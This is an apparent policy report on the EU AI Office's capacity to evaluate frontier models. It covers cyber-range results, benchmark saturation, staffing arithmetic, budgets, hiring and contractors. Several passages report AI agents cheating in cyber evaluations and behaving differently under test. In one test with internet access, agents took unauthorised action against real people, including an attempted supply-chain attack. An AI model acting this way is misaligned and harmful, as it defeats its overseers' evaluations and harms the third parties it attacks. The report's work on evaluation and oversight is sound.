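The Zero Energy test, in which models try to break into a simulated company, shows how much interpretation even a clear result requires. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two Astra models can compromise a more secure network without human help.

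Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits of UK AISI's test. The test network had automated security controls but no team of defenders. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended, almost as if they already had a foothold. UK AISI had also disabled the cyber safeguards used in the public version.

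The models may be able to do more than the test showed. UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. A regulator could therefore say with confidence that the two Astra models can break into this kind of network under these conditions, but it would need more evidence before saying that the public version could break into a real bank.

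Evaluators may disagree about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's observed abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". But UK AISI regards Zero Energy as a hardened target and says its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber ability. The two evaluators may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened". If the Commission wants to base an order on such a finding, it should define "hardened" before the test begins.

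Inspectors also have to find out how a model reached its score. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains why UK AISI increasingly reads transcripts, the logs of what an agent did during a task. A pass rate doesn't show whether the model could have solved more tasks with more engineering, or whether it cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Reading transcripts takes subject experts a lot of time, although software can help them find the passages that need attention.

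### Writing it up

The final report has to let other people check the result without teaching them how to carry out an attack. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models behind individual scores. That is reasonable for a research body describing general trends, but the Office would have to explain its finding to the model's company, which would want to know the exact version, settings and scoring rules.

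Good tools help with inspection. UK AISI has published Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so others can at least examine the method even when the questions stay private. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy appeared on 1 December, 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. That delay was more than four times as long as the testing, though writing may not account for all of it.

### How quickly a test goes out of date

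A test stops discriminating when all the models that matter pass it, or when they all fail. Cyber tests have recently reached the first condition very quickly:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system | No model had completed it by the end of April 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
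| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 |
| Irregular's network attack tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 94% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Irregular's tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol: 85% | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Irregular's tasks on evading detection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | GPT-6 Astra: 52% |

UK AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer, but both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it. The speed of progress makes this less surprising. UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the time horizon slightly more than doubles during the five months it takes to build a range. That estimate used a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper, so the time horizon would double roughly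 every three months and triple before the range is ready.

Public benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. A blog post by the company noze, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The new flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, rebuilding the test made it informative again.

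Old tests still have some uses. A model that completes The Last Ones has a dangerous ability, even if a dozen other models have it too. An easier test can also distinguish between models behind the frontier, which will include many of the models the Office supervises. UK AISI found in July 2026 that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

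Evaluators can also distinguish models by measuring time and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so their pass rates were identical, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI also plans a new version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, to test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

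A regulator still needs to keep building new tests. If it only reran its first set, within months it would be unable to assess the most capable models.

### Fixed costs

Some requirements are nearly the same whether an inspector tests one model or many. The most important is a secure place to test them. UK AISI learned this in July 2026, during a cyber evaluation it had thought was routine. It had given the AI agents internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities.

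UK AISI found that the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services that other people rely on. By 1 October the institute had changed the security of its test environment, and it said work remained. For Zero Energy, it kept internet access off throughout, which made the test safer but less realistic.

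A government that tests dangerous models can therefore cause an incident itself. It needs isolated networks, people who monitor them, and a way to stop a run at any hour. It also has to look for its own mistakes. In another exercise, UK AISI's engineering, security and cyber teams spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of the institute's research platform for configuration errors. They found and fixed several real problems.

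Some tests require less computing power than one might expect. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy range would have cost about $2,000 in total, surely far less than building the range. A broad set of tasks requires more computing power. Running 95 tasks 10 times each would take up to 2.4 billion tokens with a limit of 2.5 million per run, and up to 47.5 billion with a limit of 50 million. Actual use would be lower because many runs would end before reaching the limit.

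Private test sets take a lot of work because people have to write the questions, check them and keep them secret. UK AISI said in November 2024 that its first sets had taken "thousands of hours" to build. If the questions leak, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores stop being reliable.

Testing models for dangerous knowledge adds another cost. Inspectors need secure storage, strict rules on who may read what, and graders they can trust with dangerous information, such as a good answer to a virology question. An agency has to pay for most of this before it inspects its first model.

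### From one model to many

A simple formula gives the number of evaluators an agency needs:

evaluators = models per year × risk areas × person-weeks per area ÷ productive weeks per person

Suppose an agency inspects 20 models a year in five risk areas. Each area takes 12 person-weeks per model, and each evaluator has 40 productive weeks a year after holidays, illness, training and meetings. The inspections take 20 × 5 × 12 = 1,200 person-weeks a year, so the agency needs 1,200 ÷ 40 = 30 evaluators. This count excludes the people who build tools and new tests, run the secure systems or do the legal work.

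Published evidence supports some of these inputs better than others. UK AISI's 30 systems in two years come to about 15 a year, which would reduce the answer to 22.5 evaluators. Five areas match the institute's own list, though it may not have tested every system in all of them. The 40 productive weeks are an assumption, and so are the 12 person-weeks. One possible breakdown of those 12 weeks is as follows:

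| Step | Skills and equipment | Person-weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Agree on access | Lawyer, engineer; secure file exchange | 0.5 | Assumption; all five areas share one agreement |
| Choose the risks | Threat specialists | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Adapt the tests | Subject experts, software engineers; existing test sets | 2.5 | Assumption; excludes building new tests |
| Elicit full ability | Machine-learning engineers; computing time | 4 | UK AISI's two-week cyber experiment, assuming two people |
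| Compare with experts | Subject experts, statistician | 1 | Assumption; reuses an earlier expert score |
| Run and repeat | Engineer; isolated network, computing time | 1 | UK AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming one person |
| Judge the result | Subject experts; transcript software | 1.5 | Assumption |
| Write it up | Researchers, lawyer; secure storage | 1 | Assumption |

The size of UK AISI, which had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, provides a rough check on the 12-week figure. If 30 people worked 40 weeks each on 15 systems in five areas, they would have 16 person-weeks for each area of each system. But these researchers also built tests and did other research, and the team may have changed in size during the two years, so the comparison suggests only that 12 weeks is the right order of magnitude.

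Changing one input at a time shows which assumptions matter most:

| Case | Models | Areas | Person-weeks | Productive weeks | Evaluators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 20 | 5 | 12 | 40 | 30 |
| UK AISI's pace | 15 | 5 | 12 | 40 | 22.5 |
| Without a separate safeguards area | 20 | 4 | 12 | 40 | 24 |
| Mostly automated tests | 20 | 5 | 6 | 40 | 15 |
| Longer elicitation and more human studies | 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
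| More time lost to other duties | 20 | 5 | 12 | 35 | 34.3 |
| Twice as many models | 40 | 5 | 12 | 40 | 60 |

The last case is plausible at the 2026 pace of releases. Between April and November, OpenAI alone released at least five models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol), a rate of seven or eight a year. Five companies releasing models at that rate would produce nearly 40 a year. Not all of them would be at the frontier, but there may be more than five such companies, since the Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30.

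The Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so 40 releases might legally count as only 10 models. Inspectors could examine each of those 10 fully and give the other 30 versions a shorter test of three person-weeks per area. The full inspections would take 600 person-weeks and the short ones 450, so the agency would need about 26 evaluators instead of 60. But a short test could miss a new ability, such as completing Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview did only in its newer version.

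The Act does not require the Office to evaluate every model either. If documents and dialogue were enough for three models out of four, the Office would evaluate five of the 20 models in the starting case, and the formula would give 7.5 evaluators. That would be too few in practice, because a virologist cannot cover for a network specialist who falls ill. If each of five areas needed at least three people, the Office would need at least 15 evaluators, however few models it inspected.

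The formula also works only if work arrives evenly through the year. If an agency had to fit 12 person-weeks of work per area into the four working days that UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, it would need 15 people in each area, or 75 in total, for a single model. The Office can avoid most of this pressure by inspecting models after their release, but several companies may still release important models in the same month.

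Building new tests requires dedicated staff. If four people take five months to build a cyber range, and the range stays useful for no longer than that, those four people will be building ranges all year. The other risk areas may change more slowly, but someone still has to replace old questions and recruit new experts for comparison.

The AI Office's AI Safety unit had 38 people at the end of July 2026. Thirty full-time evaluators would take up nearly four-fifths of that unit, which also has to read companies' documents, follow up incident reports and identify new risks. The Office could probably carry out a few thorough inspections a year with its current staff if it already has the tests and secure systems. It could not inspect 20 models in five areas without neglecting much of its other work.

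## Paying for and hiring the specialists

*Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) estimates that the Office will take on about 40 contract agents during 2027, mainly in its two enforcement units. A contract agent is a Commission employee on a fixed-term contract, outside the permanent civil service. The Commission first asked for 38 of these posts in November 2025, so the last recruits may start work two years after the request. Much of that wait comes from ordinary EU procedure, which would also delay hiring in other policy areas, such as fisheries.

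### What the Commission asked for

The request is in the financial statement attached to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that widened the Office's job to include AI systems such as ChatGPT. Officials estimated that the new tasks required 53 full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one full-time post, or part-time posts that add up to one. The Office would find 15 of the 53 among its existing staff:

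- five permanent officials
- five contract agents with legal and procedural skills
- three contract agents to run a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new AI systems
- two people to manage IT tools

The other 38 posts would be new. To justify them, the Commission wrote that its current staff levels "are only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". This implies that in November 2025, nine months before it had the power to inspect a general-purpose model, the Commission thought it had enough people to supervise such models.

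Five MEPs from different political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026 to warn that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). They were probably right, since 20 full model inspections a year could occupy most of the safety unit.

None of the 38 posts is officially for inspecting models, but the Office may use some of them for that, because the July call lists testing models for systemic risk among the tasks of its technology specialists.

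The posts are cheap by the standards of the EU budget. The Commission put the total cost of all 53 FTE at EUR 4.1 million in 2026, EUR 7.7 million in 2027 and EUR 8.2 million a year after that. The 2027 figure is about four cents in every EUR 1,000 of EU spending. It includes EUR 4.86 million for 48 contract agents and seconded national experts, or about EUR 101,000 each. At that rate, the 38 new people would cost about EUR 3.8 million a year. A permanent official costs EUR 188,000 on the same basis.

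The statement sets aside much less for equipment, with EUR 0.5 million a year for operations (enough to employ five contract agents) and nothing for IT. The Office may have other money for testing, but this request would pay for few cyber ranges. The Commission chose to measure success in the new tasks by the number of AI systems under supervision and the number of companies that ask to use the sandbox. Neither number measures how many inspections the Office completes or how long they take.

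### Who controls the money

The Commission originally budgeted for 48 external staff to work for six months of 2026. But Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not adopt the Omnibus until 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The legislation took eight months, which is quick for an EU law, but this used up the time in which the Commission had hoped to recruit.

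The adopted law promises the Office adequate resources but does not guarantee the 38 posts, so their number still depends on the budget. The EU plans its spending at three levels, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis of the next long-term budget. A framework that typically lasts seven years sets the ceilings, an annual budget gives each programme its money for the year, and the programmes' own work plans divide that money further. The new posts depend on all three because the Commission wants to pay for them from Digital Europe, a programme that also funds AI projects. For 2027, the Commission planned to move EUR 6.3 million from the programme's AI projects to staff and related costs. The Office's inspectors are therefore competing for money with the European AI industry that the EU wants to promote.

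Parliament and the Council decide the annual budget together, based on a Commission draft. The Council of the EU's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) proposed cutting EUR 55 million from Digital Europe, about seven times the yearly cost of the 53 FTE. The Council also wanted to freeze non-salary support costs at their 2026 level. In October, Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse every Council cut, according to *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026) by Parliament's research service, EPRS.

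Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's 2027 budget on 11 November (EPRS, *Budgetary procedure 2027*, 2026). Parliament then adopted the budget by 406 votes to 184 (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026).

The budget deal is probably good news for the Office. The Council of the EU's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) restores a support line for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to the EUR 89.7 million the Commission requested. The Council had wanted to cut it to EUR 77.4 million. If negotiators treated Digital Europe the same way, the Commission can pay for the new posts. But this evidence is indirect, because the Horizon line does not pay for AI Office staff.

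The budget rules probably also explain why all 38 posts are temporary, although the preamble to the Omnibus calls for permanent personnel. The Council of the EU expects "stable staffing levels" in the EU's administration and noted that the Commission had drawn up the 2027 budget accordingly. Unlike contract agents paid from Digital Europe, new permanent officials would count against the administrative budget.

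That solution lasts only until the end of 2027, when Digital Europe and the current seven-year framework both end. Someone who joins the Office that autumn will soon depend on a budget that did not exist when they applied. Scott (2026) reports in *EU’s Digital Sovereignty Push Runs Up Against Budget Cuts for Civil Society* that the EU wants to agree on the framework for 2028 to 2034 by the end of 2026, so that it can pass the necessary laws in 2027. According to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*, the Commission has asked for 2,500 additional staff for EU bodies in that framework, partly because of a shortage of experts in AI and IT security. The Commission also says an earlier staff cut of 5% has limited its ability to respond to urgent needs.

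### The rules for applicants

The Commission advertised the posts in July, before it had the money, and closed applications on 8 September. This was sensible, because it could build a pool of candidates while Parliament and the Council were still arguing over the budget. But it also meant that the Commission could not promise candidates a job, and in the call it reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the next seven-year framework.

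The call has four profiles: technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. It does not give the number of hires for each, so the number of people who can test a model may be well below 40. The technical profile includes model evaluation, the security of model weights, AI hardware, forecasting, and risk areas such as biology and cyber-attacks. Lawyers need at least two years of relevant experience, or three if they have only a bachelor's degree. The call sets no such minimum for technologists, which makes it easier to hire talented people early in their careers.

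Every applicant must be a citizen of an EU country, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second. The job is in Brussels. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to a total of six years.

Candidates must also pass EPSO CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice test for EU contract staff, but they need only have registered for it when they apply. Whenever a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches its database of applications and may invite the best matches to the test, an interview or both. Passing does not guarantee an offer. Someone who applied in September 2026 could wait 15 months for a job, or never be contacted about one.

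The posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules, which the call does not explain. These rules may matter more here than in most Commission jobs, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies the Office supervises, and some will hold shares in them. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an inspector who has to stay out of every case involving a former employer is much less useful.

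### Pay

Job postings for the Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year (roughly EUR 46,000 to EUR 101,000), according to Transformer. EU staff also pay little tax on their salaries. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few have received hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the smallest seven-figure package is more than eight times the Office's highest advertised salary. This comparison overstates the gap for many recruits, since a young researcher who could join the Office would not necessarily get such an offer. The Office may even pay someone leaving a university more than they earned there.

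UK AISI is a fairer comparison. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about GBP 65,000 to GBP 145,000, including an allowance on top of normal civil-service pay. The top of that range is around 60% above the Office's, so UK AISI can win recruits from the Office even though it pays a small fraction of what a leading AI company can.

András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blames the Commission's rigid pay scales. Paying each of 30 evaluators an extra EUR 100,000 a year would cost EUR 3 million, less than 0.002% of the EU budget. But Parliament and the Council set the pay rules for contract staff in law, and an exception for AI specialists would lead others, such as the EU's cybersecurity experts, to demand the same. The pay gap is therefore mostly a political choice, although the Commission can't fix it alone and no public employer could close it completely.

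### Slow hiring and strong recruits

Recruitment was taking several months when Transformer investigated it in September 2025. Risto Uuk said that some candidates had accepted other jobs while waiting for the Commission. The best candidates presumably drop out first, because they have the most offers.

The citizenship rule also limits whom the Office can hire. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality is "very small". Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay, or prefer European AI centres such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. By contrast, UK AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it recruited staff from the Office at least twice in 2025. The Office cannot hire a British researcher unless that person also has an EU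 passport.

Transformer also found pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities, which slows hiring further. Baneth doubts that any formal rule requires this and thinks the pressure more likely reflects an unspoken political wish for staff with diverse perspectives. A small country may well trust an inspection team more if its members don't all come from France and Germany. But a strict balance would allow only one or two people per country in a team of 38, which makes little sense if the Office needs three virologists.

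Recruitment problems seem to have limited the size of the safety unit more than its quality. Its early recruits came from Oxford, Google and UK AISI, and most of its staff have technical backgrounds, although a technical background does not necessarily include experience of testing frontier models. Some specialists evidently accept lower pay for the chance to enforce the first law of its kind.

Two departures in a year would be normal turnover for an office of more than 125 people, though Transformer relied on LinkedIn profiles and may have missed others. Losing two experienced evaluators from a unit of fewer than 40 would be more serious, but it is unclear which unit the two left.

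The six-year limit may cause more trouble than resignations. If all 40 new people stayed the full six years, the Office would have to replace about seven a year once recruitment was spread evenly. If they stayed three years on average, it would have to replace about 13 a year. The Commission also hired 27 technology specialists in 2024, and if they have the same kind of contract, they must all leave or find another type of post in 2030.

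In a field that changes this quickly, temporary contracts let the Commission hire people whose skills fit the latest models. They also let it create posts without adding permanent officials. But a specialist who knows the job will end has a reason to stay on good terms with future employers, some of which the Office inspects.

### Becoming a useful inspector

New employees need training before they can lead an inspection. A machine-learning engineer has to learn how to record evidence so that it withstands a legal challenge, and a competition lawyer has to learn technical concepts such as scaffolds. Both have to learn the Office's security rules. It seems reasonable to assume that this takes six months for someone who has tested models before and a year for someone who has not.

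The Commission's work under the Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how much experience helps. The law's duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph points out that the team was larger and had years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office can borrow lawyers with that background, but the Commission has no older department staffed by people who have tested frontier models.

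New inspectors also need models to practise on. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August 2026.

Training new inspectors also takes up experienced colleagues' time. If each of 40 newcomers needed one day a week of a colleague's time for six months, the Office would spend about 208 person-weeks on training, equivalent to five people working for a year. During those months, it would have less time for inspections.

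The table follows one of the 38 posts through the whole process. Its last line assumes six months of training.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---:|
| Commission proposes the post | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Parliament and Council adopt the Omnibus | 8 July 2026 | 8 |
| Applications close | 8 September 2026 | 10 |
| Parliament adopts the 2027 budget | By 25 November 2026 | 12 |
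| New employee starts | January to December 2027 | 13 to 25 |
| New employee can work as an inspector | July 2027 to June 2028 | 19 to 31 |

The Commission therefore needs one and a half to two and a half years to get from requesting an inspector to having one at work. Training takes six months of that, and the law, the budget and the selection process take the rest. The Commission has already shortened the wait by advertising jobs before the budget was ready.

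### Taxes or fees

EU taxpayers fund the AI Office. The form the Commission used for its request has a column for staff paid from fees, but the Commission entered no posts there. Model providers do not pay for routine supervision under the AI Act, although several other regulators charge the companies they supervise.

The Commission already collects such a fee under the DSA. Very large platforms and search engines pay its supervision costs, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income in the previous year. The fee funds staff without taking money from another programme, and the total can rise as the Commission supervises more companies. But platforms can challenge the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court gave the Commission up to 12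 months to correct this and kept the fees in place in the meantime.

If the EU copied that fee for AI, a company that makes no profit would pay nothing, because the cap is calculated from net income. This would be true even if the company spent billions on training the models the Office had to inspect. A fee based on turnover or training compute would avoid this.

Banks pay the whole cost of their supervision by the European Central Bank (ECB), more than EUR 600 million a year. Larger and riskier banks pay more. The ECB sets the fees and decides how many supervisors to hire, so it doesn't wait for Parliament and the Council to agree on a budget. It also has its own staff rules and pay scales. This arrangement is probably the best of the three for speed and independence from governments, but it is also the hardest to copy because the ECB's autonomy comes from the EU treaties.

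In the United States, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was more than $4 million in 2025. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the following decade. In return for the fees, it accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress has to renew the system every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Critics argue that the system gives companies too much influence over the agency and encourages reviewers to rush.

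AI companies have little reason to support a generous fee for the AI Office, because they don't need its approval to launch a model. Drug companies that pay for more FDA reviewers get their products to market sooner, but paying for more inspectors would mainly bring AI companies more inspections.

Employing 160 people at EUR 101,000 each would cost a modest total of about EUR 16 million a year. Divided equally among 30 companies, that is roughly EUR 540,000 each, which is trivial for Google but serious for a start-up. A fair fee would therefore have to depend on the size of the company or the risk of its models.

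A fee would protect the Office from annual budget cuts, and companies would have little influence over it if the law fixed the formula. The fee alone would not make recruitment much faster, because the same citizenship, pay and testing rules would still apply to new staff. It would also require another change to the AI Act. At the speed of the Omnibus, that would take about eight months from proposal to adoption, and the Commission would then still have to calculate and collect the fee.

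### How many people would be enough

The two enforcement units had 71 people when their new powers began, according to Politis, or 72 by the count a Commission official gave Soares. The Commission's plan would bring them to about 112 by the end of 2027 if all the new people join these units and the Office replaces everyone who leaves.

Pour Demain, a European non-profit, found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts repeated the figure in an open letter. Axel Voss's figure of at least 200 for the two units together dates from December 2024, before the Omnibus gave them more work.

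A rough calculation helps to judge these targets. Suppose the Office carries out 20 full model inspections a year with 30 evaluators. Suppose it also has 20 people building new tests (four in each of five risk areas), ten running secure systems, and the 34 now in the compliance unit. It would then need 94 people. With 40 inspections a year, it would need 60 evaluators and 124 people in total. Adding the Commission's estimate of 53 full-time equivalent staff for AI systems brings the two totals to 147 and 177.

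| | 20 inspections a year | 40 inspections a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaluators | 30 | 60 |
| Test builders | 20 | 20 |
| Secure systems | 10 | 10 |
| Compliance unit | 34 | 34 |
| **Models only** | **94** | **124** |
| AI systems | 53 | 53 |
| **Models and systems** | **147** | **177** |

On these assumptions, both outside targets are somewhat high. Pour Demain's 160 people for models is well above the estimate of 124, and Voss's 200 is above the estimate of 177. But the Commission's plan for about 112 people is further below the totals for both jobs than Voss's target is above the larger one. The calculation leaves out managers, training and responses to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which would raise the numbers. If the Office inspected only five models a year with a minimum team of 15 evaluators, it would still need 132 people for both jobs, because test building, security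 and legal work would hardly shrink.

AI Founders predicts that a small team will mostly react to complaints, but that systematic enforcement will become possible once the team has even half of the 160 people requested. The two units together would pass 80 people early in 2027. That may be enough to check paperwork, but 80 people could not also test many frontier models.

The pace of hiring is also a constraint. The two units would have to add 16 people a year to grow from 112 at the end of 2027 to Pour Demain's target of 160 by the end of 2030, or 29 a year to reach Voss's target of 200. The whole Office recently grew by about two people a month, or 24 a year. Pour Demain's target is within reach if most new staff go to enforcement, but Voss's would require faster recruitment. Money should not be the main obstacle, since the 88 extra people for Voss's target would be 3.5% of the 2,500 specialists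 that the Commission wants in the next long-term budget.

### Inside or outside the Commission

Parliament wanted a more independent AI Office from the beginning. Its June 2023 position on the AI Act proposed a separate EU body with its own legal personality, though mainly to coordinate national authorities and not to fine companies. The final law left the Office inside the Commission.

The case for moving the AI Office out of the Commission is mostly political. The Commission that would fine an American AI company is also responsible for trade talks with the United States, whose president has threatened the EU over earlier fines. The head of the AI Office cannot fine a company alone, because the Commission makes that decision. A separate authority could open a case because its inspectors had found a serious problem, without first weighing the effect on car exports to the United States. Companies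 might also trust its findings more if it were not also promoting European AI.

Turning the AI Office into an independent agency would do little for recruitment. EU agencies generally follow the same rules on citizenship, contracts and pay as the Commission. They also depend on the EU budget, and the Council of the EU proposed to limit spending increases at established agencies to 2% in 2027. It also wanted to cut EUR 11 million from the funding for the planned EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse. An independent AI agency would avoid these constraints only if legislators also gave it income from fees and its own staff rules.

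If the Office moved out of the Commission and became a separate agency, a company could challenge its power to decide which models are too risky to sell, because the EU's Court of Justice has long restricted how much discretion the Commission or legislators can give an agency. The move would also separate the Office's staff from the Commission's competition lawyers and DSA investigators, whose experience it needs.

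Setting up an independent AI authority would also take years. The Commission proposed an independent authority against money laundering in July 2021, which will not supervise financial firms directly until 2028. If the Commission proposed an AI authority in early 2027 and the process took equally long, the authority would start supervising companies in the middle of 2033. By then, the six-year contracts of the first people hired in 2027 would have run out.

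## Using outside experts and contractors

A contractor can start work for the AI Office sooner than a new employee. In April 2025 the Commission announced a EUR 9.08 million tender for help testing general-purpose models, and the first contractors began nine months later. The 38 employees the Commission asked for in November 2025 will start 13 to 25 months after that request. The Office can also consult its Scientific Panel, whose 60 members the Commission appointed in June 2026.

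Outside experts and contractors can build and run tests, but the Office still needs its own specialists to decide what to test, notice bad work and defend the results against challenges from the company whose model was tested.

### The EUR 9.08 million tender

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the tender had six contracts, called lots, which organisations could bid for separately.

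| Lot | Subject | Value (EUR million) |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | 1.80 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets similar tasks for the contractors on the five risk lots. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what threshold for concern to set on test results. They then build new tests that stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief the Office on new models and incidents. On request, they carry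 out complex evaluations such as red-teaming, in which testers pose as attackers, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists FAR.AI's partners as SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. The consortium's subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot.

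Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical lot. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. It is less clear who leads the other four lots.

The tender lets the Office avoid some of the hiring rules. SecureBio is American and GovAI is British, so their staff can work on tests for the Office without being EU citizens, holding a language certificate or taking a multiple-choice exam. They can also earn more than the Commission's pay scales allow.

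But the tender pays for few people. Spread over three years, it comes to about EUR 3 million a year, which is what the Commission would budget for 30 contract agents. If a private specialist costs EUR 200,000 a year including overheads, that money pays for 15 specialists across all six lots. On the assumptions used earlier, 20 full inspections a year would need 30 evaluators, and these 15 specialists also have to build the tests.

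### From announcement to first tests

The Commission took much of 2025 to choose its contractors. Bids were due on 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Technopolis held its inception meeting with the Office in January 2026, and FAR.AI announced its award on 2 February.

The Commission has not announced when the first tests were ready. Existing tests were probably the quickest to deliver. SecureBio (2026) said it would integrate tests it already had, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and build new ones to fill the gaps. New tests take longer because the workshops come first. If the workshops took three months and building a test took five, as it did for UK AISI's Zero Energy range, the first new tests would have been ready around September 2026.

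| Step | Date | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---:|
| Commission announces the tender | April 2025 | 0 |
| Bids due | 25 August 2025 | 4 |
| Technopolis starts work | January 2026 | 9 |
| Office's enforcement powers begin | 2 August 2026 | 16 |
| First new tests ready (estimate) | September 2026 | 17 |
| Technopolis contract ends | End of 2028 | 44 |

Contracting was faster than recruitment but too slow to give the Office a full set of private tests by the time its powers began. The Commission could have avoided this by announcing the tender in 2024, when the Act was already law. Cyber tests can go out of date within months, so the contractors will have to keep replacing the ones they build until 2028.

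### What the Scientific Panel can do

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or should be subject to the duties for models with systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, demand changes or close the alert without acting. If the Office needs more evidence, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.

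At least a third of the panel's members must agree before it can ask the Commission to request information from a company, and the Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the member leading the task and up to two others may see the reply. This protects trade secrets, but it could leave most of the panel voting on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence behind it.

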